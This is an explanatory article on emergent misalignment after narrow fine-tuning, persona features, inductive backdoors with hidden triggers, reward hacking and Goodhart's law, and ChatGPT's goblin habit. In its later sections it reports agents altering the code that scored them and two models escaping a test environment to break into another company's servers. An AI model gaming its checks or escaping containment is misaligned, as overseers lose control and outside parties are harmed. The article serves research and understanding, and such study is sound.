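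The format of the answer also affected the insecure-code models. They gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of a Python string, a piece of text inside a program. This happened even with models that had appeared normal on the plain questions.

One early suspicion was that the effect depends on chatbots' safety training, which might teach a model to represent good and bad behaviour as opposites, so that a small change could switch it from one to the other. Betley and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning, the model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a small web application for it to complete. The version trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, and the version trained on secure code did so much less often, so the effect does not require safety training. The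 exact rates are less certain, because a web page that pops up the message "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

If the harmful behaviour developed only after the model had learned to write insecure code, a developer could stop the training in time. To check, the researchers tested the model every ten training steps, with five random seeds. Before step 40, the models trained on insecure code began to write different code from those trained on secure code. Their alignment began to differ after about step 40. From then on, the models trained on insecure code became better at the task and more misaligned. A developer who stopped at step 40 would therefore have a model that had learned only part of the task. These results come from one model with fairly weak misalignment, but they do not support early stopping as a simple cure.

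### Differences from neighbouring failures

In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. The insecure-code model was trained to imitate example answers, so it had no score to exploit.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns to pursue a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end. The behaviour in emergent misalignment is more scattered. A model may recommend a hitman in one answer and expired medicines in the next, with no obvious goal behind them.

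Emergent misalignment also differs from a model ceasing to refuse harmful requests. The insecure-code models mostly continued to refuse explicit requests for harmful material but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did the opposite. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar difference in their misaligned models, which showed no strong signal on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests. A developer who checks only whether a model still refuses may therefore miss emergent misalignment.

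These are differences in behaviour, and the causes can overlap. Training that rewards cheating, for example, can also produce harmful behaviour elsewhere.

### Why training might favour the broad change

The 6,000 coding examples fit at least two rules: "write insecure code" and "act like someone who wishes the user harm". Testing the model on held-out coding tasks cannot show which rule it learned, so the set-up is underspecified, and something other than the data must lead the model to learn the broader rule.

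The arithmetic of the hospital example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is 3s + c for a coding question and 3s + m for a medical one, where s is the weight on a feature that all topics share, and c and m are the weights on features specific to code and to medicine. All three weights start at zero, and training on code raises the coding tendency to 1. The shared feature has an input of 3 and the code feature an input of 1, so s grows three times as fast as c, and they end at 0.3 and 0.1. The medical tendency rises to 0.9, even though the training data contained no medical questions and m is still zero. A narrow solution (s = 0, c = 1) fits the data equally well but needs larger weights, so gradient descent from zero does not reach it.

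Real networks are more complicated than this example, which only shows that a narrow lesson will spread if the model already has a strong feature that it uses across many topics. The leading explanations differ mostly in how they describe that feature and whether they address why training uses it.

#### A villain learned from text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it in the activations of GPT-4o, the numbers that its units put out while it processes a text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large stock, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations. They picked the 1,000 features that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning, then tested each by steering,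 which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations h while the model answers:

h → h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

The feature with the greatest effect responds, in ordinary web text, to the speech of morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several other influential features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

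One proposed explanation is that a model learns patterns for many kinds of speaker during pretraining. When the model is later trained on examples of insecure code, strengthening the pattern for a villain makes that code more probable, which lowers the loss. The same pattern also affects what the model writes about unrelated subjects, such as husbands and money.

If this explanation is right, the subject of the training data should matter little, and Wang and colleagues found that to be the case. They produced broad misalignment by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers also produced broad misalignment. Since rewards convey little information, the broad pattern was probably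 already present in the model. Some of the reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in the working they wrote out before answering.

Different features and training data produced different kinds of bad behaviour, so the word "persona" can mislead if it suggests one hidden character. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, whereas those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

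Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied similar methods to four models with publicly available weights. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and reduced it nearly to the starting level in misaligned ones. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from human writing, but it cannot show that a model trained without such stories would be immune.

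#### One direction for different kinds of harm

Anna Soligo and three colleagues proposed a simpler description in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025). They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, and took the difference:

v = ⟨h⟩ misaligned − ⟨h⟩ aligned

Subtracting (h · v̂)v̂ from the activations h, where v̂ is the same direction scaled to length one, removes their component along that direction. Removing a direction obtained from one fine-tuned model also suppressed misalignment in models trained on other harmful datasets, which suggests that different kinds of bad advice change a model in a similar way.

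Newer work has traced the similarity to particular components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) by how much each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

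Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for medicine, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for sports. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers had much less effect. However, the final test used only nine prompts. The example answers that defined the direction for all three copies also came from the medical copy, so the method may exaggerate how much the copies have in common.

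Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. The original 14-billion-weight model processed the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. These differences occupied similar directions in four unrelated subject areas, including code. The average overlap was 0.513, where 1 means identical sets of directions, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

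Removing these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that, in this one model, the fine-tune works through something already present before training. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tune was supposed to teach, so they do not control broad misalignment separately.

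#### The narrow solution is harder to learn

A persona or a direction describes what changes in the model, but doesn't explain why gradient descent changes that instead of something specific to code. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and her colleagues showed that a narrow solution exists. When they added a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects, the model gave bad advice only in the area it was trained on. Without the penalty, training led to the broad solution. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of how training examples lead to harmful outputs, summarises the proposed explanation, which is that the broad solution is more stable, has a lower loss and is more influential in the pretraining distribution.

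This fits the example with the shared weight, where the broad solution was easier to learn because the feature already had a strong input. It is also compatible with the persona account, since a well-developed pattern for villains would be one reason the broad solution is easy to learn.

Researchers still disagree about whether the model in effect draws a conclusion from the data. On one view, the model treats bad answers as evidence about the kind of author who wrote them. On the other, the broad change is a by-product of weights that serve several purposes. Nadaf tried to distinguish the two by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. This should weaken the effect if it is a by-product, but strengthen it if the model is inferring something about an author, because bad answers on four subjects are stronger evidence than the same number on one. The spread-out data produced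 more misalignment, even after allowing for the greater variety. This favours the first view, though the result again comes from a single model.

### Strange results from harmless data

If models pick up what their data imply about the author, harmless data should also have odd effects. Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and five others reported several in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century even on subjects unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The old names are most common in old books, and the model reproduced other features of those books along with the names.

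The same mechanism can cause harm. In another experiment, a model was fine-tuned on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him on its own, so someone checking them one at a time would have found no reason to remove any. Yet the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

An "inductive backdoor" is a harmful response to a trigger when neither the trigger nor the response appears in the training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. It had evidently connected the training data with information about the films from its earlier training.

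These results suggest that bad intent is not a complete explanation, because neither old bird names nor a taste for Wagner implies bad intent. Inferring bad intent looks like one case of a wider tendency to infer a speaker or a setting from a few details. It is unknown whether all these cases share one mechanism. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats weird generalisation as related to emergent misalignment but potentially distinct from it.

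### How easily the effect disappears

Wang and colleagues reported that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They retrained a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After only 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment disappeared more readily than the insecure coding that the model had originally been trained to produce.

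Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and sound financial advice. About 40 examples of sound advice removed most of the misalignment, and it did not return when they went back to risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid recovery was largely an artefact of length, and that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

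Rao and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to the recovery, because they did reproduce the misalignment, with one model and mainly one dataset. It does not directly refute the result for GPT-4o, which involved other data, but it means that a fast recovery is weak evidence unless the good and bad examples differ only in quality. They also did not find the sudden internal shift that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment. The fine-tuned weights did change abruptly, but not at the same time as the behaviour.

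Dubiński and colleagues give a more serious reason to doubt that retraining fixes the problem. They took their models trained on insecure code and retrained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Diluting the bad data had the same weakness. When 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With an added instruction to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model answered safely when a user was bored on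 a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A test may therefore find no bad behaviour only because its questions did not resemble the harmful part of the training data. A developer who does not know which part was harmful will find it hard to guess which cue would trigger the behaviour.

### Misalignment or loss of ability?

Fine-tuning can also simply make a model worse. A model that has forgotten some medicine will give dangerous medical advice without any change in its disposition. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to separate the two. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, then measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items. They excluded items from the same subject area as the training data and tested the models' abilities separately.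 For each behaviour, if r is its rate before fine-tuning and r′ its rate afterwards, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50 to 70 per cent scores 0.4, because the rise is 20 of a possible 50 percentage points. A score of zero means no change.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
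| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Loss of ability may account for part of the result for Ministral, but it cannot explain most of the others. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests after fine-tuning and still became clearly more misaligned. Control models, which for twelve of the thirteen datasets were trained on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no shift, so the test questions themselves are unlikely to have provoked the bad behaviour. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

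The benchmark also shows that the standard measure of emergent misalignment, the rate on the original eight questions, can miss changes in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code, the dataset that made emergent misalignment famous, produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues still found the rate a reasonable guide to the overall size of the change.

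They found no clear relation between a model's size and its misalignment either. Betley and colleagues had seen more misalignment in GPT-4o than in its smaller version, and the name "emergent misalignment" was partly a reference to emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models. The two most recent models in the benchmark were the least affected. For Qwen3.8-27B, the reason may be technical. The fine-tuning method changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have influenced it less than the others.

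The core finding still holds despite these criticisms. Several groups, including the sceptics, have trained models on harmful answers in one area and obtained harmful answers in others, and good answers to the same prompts do not have this effect. There is now less support for the claims that the effect has one typical size and that a little good data removes it. It is also uncertain how often the effect would arise by accident, because most of the harmful datasets were written by language models, usually ones instructed to give harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

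## When the reward is only a stand-in for what was wanted

Most of the models in these experiments learned by imitating example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model gets only a score, and the score is rarely what its developers want. Nobody can directly measure whether an answer helped a user, so developers optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want, such as a rating or the number of automatic tests that a program passes.

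In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen described an early case of reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. They were training a simulated cyclist to reach a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward as it approached the goal and lost nothing as it rode away. If moving a metre away had lost the cyclist as much reward as moving a metre closer earned, a full circle would have earned nothing.

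### Is there a proxy that nobody can hack?

The cyclist's reward was easy to fix, but Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, in a strict sense, a designer can almost never close every loophole in advance. They call a proxy unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward.

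Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly, but if the model switches from always giving B to giving A half the time and C the other half, its average proxy score rises from 1 to 1.5 while its average true value falls from 2 to 1.5. When a model can mix its answers in any proportions, there is always some switch that raises the proxy average and lowers the true one, unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all the mixtures in the same order.

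A proxy can be hackable in this sense and still do no lasting harm. In the example, further training would lead the model to give A every time, which is best by both measures. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses a test based on the outcome, comparing the trained system with a base policy, a reference way of behaving such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a system optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did. A gain in true reward does not count as reward hacking, even if it is smaller than expected from the proxy score.

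Neither definition explains how a correlation that was real at the start can later fail. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy in 1975 and wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version specifies how much of the benefit disappears. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on how often the proxy's errors are very large.

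### Half the gain in the simplest case

Let V be the true value of an answer, X the error of the proxy and U the score:

U = V + X

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. If someone picks an answer because it has a high score u, how good is it on average?

The average true value and the average error of such answers must add up to u. Since V and X have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, nothing distinguishes them, so their averages are equal:

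E[V | U = u] = E[X | U = u] = u/2

Half of the apparent gain is real and the other half is error. If the variances differ, the share that is real is the slope of the line that best predicts V from U, which is their covariance divided by the variance of U:

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

An error with three times the variance of the true value would therefore leave a quarter of the gain.

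Choosing by such a proxy is still worthwhile. If both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8, which is half the score. Choosing by true value would give an average of about 2.5, so choosing by the proxy gives 71 per cent of the most that choosing among those answers could.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional form and describes it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The paper distinguishes it from three other forms. In the extremal form, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, intervening breaks that relationship, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering the marks without teaching anyone anything. In the adversarial form, somebody else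 exploits the measure.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to calling the regressional form a case of Goodhart's law, because the statistical regularity still holds at high scores. That is right for the normal case, where a higher score always means a higher average value. The person choosing was wrong only to expect the value to be as high as the score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one answer has a score of 3 with an error variance of 1, and another has a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, the first answer has an expected value of 1.5 and the second has 2, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice. When all scores are equally noisy, the correction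 shrinks them by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When a single error accounts for the score

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. The sizes of financial gains and losses are a common example.

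Suppose the true value is normal with variance 1, as before, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. The error alone then exceeds 10 about once in a thousand answers. An error above 5 is eight times as likely, but the true value would have to supply the other 5 points, and a true value above 5 occurs only about three times in ten million answers. Almost every score above 10 therefore comes from an ordinary answer with a very large error. When the errors are normal too, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from 5 points of each than from 10 points of either one.

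With heavy-tailed errors, answers that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03. With normal errors, the averages are just over 5 and just over 50. So when the errors are heavy-tailed, mild selection on the proxy helps a little, but severe selection barely helps, because the selected answers are close to a random draw.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. If the error is independent of the true value, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then

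E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

and the whole gain disappears. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit. The comparison between the two tails is essential. The symmetry argument for the simplest case did not use the normal distribution, so half the gain survives even with heavy-tailed errors, provided the true value has the same distribution and a finite mean.

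El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn a similar result into a rule of thumb for errors with a heavy power-law tail. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough estimates from a simple model, but they show why a high correlation on ordinary cases is weak support for choosing the best-scoring case.

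Developers usually try to contain the damage by penalising a model for moving away from the version they started with. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) the new model's. Heavy tails defeat this measure. With the error distribution above, answers whose error exceeds 1,000 occur once in a billion. A model that gave them once in a thousand would raise its average score by about 1.5, yet D would be only about 0.013. If the errors were normal with variance 1, like the true values, the same rise would require a D of at least 0.56. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a model can reach any average score it likes at a distance as close to zero as it likes. If the true value has a light tail, its average has then hardly moved.

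The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the score and the distance. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, though a bound can introduce a new error. For example, a program that trades shares would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward were the same for all losses beyond a certain size.

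### What happens with real reward models

The proxy that matters most for chatbots is the reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot then trains on that network's predictions. (Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users as a reward, which has problems of its own.)

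*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far such a proxy can be trusted. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score. One simple method was to have the language model write n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest.

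The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under the best-of-n method followed

R = d · (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so they had predicted the decline. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve of the same general kind. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but a KL penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early, at least with their settings.

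Independent normal errors would slow the rise in the gold score but never stop it, so they cannot explain a decline. Heavy tails could, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, and only one of the other tests was ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores also found little. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would move a long way from its original behaviour (a KL divergence of about 13) and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so rare enormous errors may still exist.

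Kwa and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that the error depends on the true value. Correlation alone is not enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied value and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true value of answers that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

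When the variances are equal, this is still half of m, whatever the covariance. The numerator is the covariance between the true value and the score, so a proxy that was positively correlated with the true value at the start remains useful.

The dependence has to take another form. In an example that Kwa and colleagues give, the true value V is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is perfectly accurate except when V lies between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with variance 4. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of V. Yet an extremely high score nearly always comes from a mediocre answer that the proxy overrated, because that is much commoner than a truly extraordinary answer. However strictly someone selects, the average true value cannot get far beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but answers near the upper edge of the range reach a high score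 most easily, so it should be 1.)

Selecting for a high score can also give worse results than not selecting. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with low true values, and the average true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. A reward model that gave confident answers high scores whether or not they were correct would behave somewhat like this, since its largest errors would be on confident wrong answers.

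A developer who knows roughly where the peak lies can stop before it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. In both studies, the gold model could score any number of answers at almost no cost. A developer who relies on real people has to pay for fresh judgements during training to find out whether the true score has begun to fall.

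### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

The experiments with gold models show how much value is lost but reveal little about what a model does to earn its score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit from the reward that encouraged it to the released product. The habit was harmless, but few companies have published such a complete account of unplanned behaviour in a system that millions of people use.

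OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, so staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

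Mentions of the creatures became much more common after GPT-5.4 came out, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. The personality's written instructions were to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, with no mention of goblins.

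The instructions explained part of the pattern, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher, doing so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited.

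That figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, not a measure of how strongly it favoured them. The comparison also cannot show that the creature words themselves earned the extra reward. Playful answers are more likely to contain a goblin, so a reward that measured playfulness fairly well would favour goblins on average without responding to the word. The effect on the model is much the same either way. Training reinforces the qualities that made answers good along with words that merely appear alongside those qualities, so the goblin was in effect a shortcut, like the ink marks around skin lesions.

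OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, its staff tracked mentions during training both with and without those instructions. The rate was always much lower without the instructions, but the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if training had raised the model's general tendency to use the word. A language model gives each possible next word a number and turns the numbers into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's number multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every context. The effects of narrow fine-tuning can spread in a similar way, as emergent misalignment shows.

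Reuse of the model's own answers provided another route. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

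After the fourth step, the mentions of goblins no longer depended on the reward, because they were in the training examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model also mentioned frogs often, but most of those mentions were relevant.

#### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not selected.

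For GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, and Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* notes that it appeared twice in the published prompt. Such an instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, and OpenAI published a command that users could run to delete it and allow the model to mention the creatures freely again.

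OpenAI's account is persuasive about where the habit began. The habit was concentrated in one personality and one reward favoured it, and both facts point to the same source. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have affected all the personalities. The account is less conclusive about how the habit spread. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, or without the reused answers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. The company says only that the evidence taken together "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, and no one else can check the data.

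The problem was easier to detect because the symptom was a single odd word that anyone could count. If the same reward had made the model slightly overconfident or slightly more likely to agree with users, they might not have noticed, and no simple search would have found the change.

### Do the goblins confirm older fears?

Some commentators took the episode as support for an older worry. In a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because nobody told it what else mattered. The goblins support part of this reasoning. A training signal for one thing reinforced another that nobody wanted, and the unwanted behaviour appeared in settings where the signal had never applied. Neither step required an especially clever model.

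The paperclip machine, however, has a goal rather than just a habit. It makes plans, gathers resources and prevents people from interfering. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to mention goblins. A system with that aim might have steered conversations towards folklore, or switched to imps once the instruction ruled out goblins. The closest example of an unprompted goblin came when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, but the model may simply be bad at drawing. It is also doubtful whether the goblin habit counts as reward hacking in the strict sense of *Correlated Proxies*, because the Nerdy answers may well have been better than before, apart from the goblins.

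A more careful version of the fear relies on Goodhart's law. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue in roughly these steps:

1. No training procedure satisfies its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the size of the network are all limited.
2. No formal objective captures exactly what its developers want.
3. There is therefore always a gap between what they want and what the system optimises.
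4. Under strong enough optimisation, such a gap plausibly leads by default to outcomes that get worse as the score improves.
5. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so there has to be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems.

The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The fourth is the weakest, because the existence of a gap does not determine its effect. The mathematical results that Maier and colleagues rely on include cases where half the gain survives indefinitely, cases where it disappears, and cases where the outcome gets worse. Which case applies depends on the tails of the error distribution and on how the errors relate to the true value. Maier and colleagues reply that the favourable cases need narrow conditions that developers cannot verify. Being unable to verify them is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the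 errors are of the worst kind.

The claim about the breaking point also needs qualifying, because Gao and colleagues did predict the decline from weaker optimisation of the same kind. Their prediction depended on having a gold score they could measure at every stage and on nothing else changing. Such a prediction would be much less reliable for a system that gains new abilities as it trains, because data from earlier versions would not show loopholes that those versions could not exploit.

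Maier and colleagues also assume that capable agents would tend to keep themselves running and resist correction, since both help with almost any objective. The goblins are not evidence for that. Agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, provide better evidence of what models will do to get a high score. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models working on programming tasks sometimes altered the code that scored them or copied a stored answer they had found.

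In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from the company's closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help them with the test. The models were running without their usual safeguards. Breaking into another company's servers is much closer to the older fears than a verbal tic is, but the models did it during a single test, which is still very different from pursuing a permanent goal like the paperclip machine's.

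## Systems that learn from users, from one another and from their own output

ChatGPT's goblins became more common partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training examples. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or rewards it later learns from. A developer who trains a model on a fixed collection of photographs can study the data before training, but in a feedback loop the next batch of data does not exist yet. Its contents will depend on how the current model behaves and how people or other machines respond. A small bias can grow with each round of training, die out, or swing back and forth.

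### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of the paper's examples is a bank that charges more interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that 6 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted default, p, leads the bank to charge enough extra interest to raise the real figure by b points:

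actual rate = 6 + b · p

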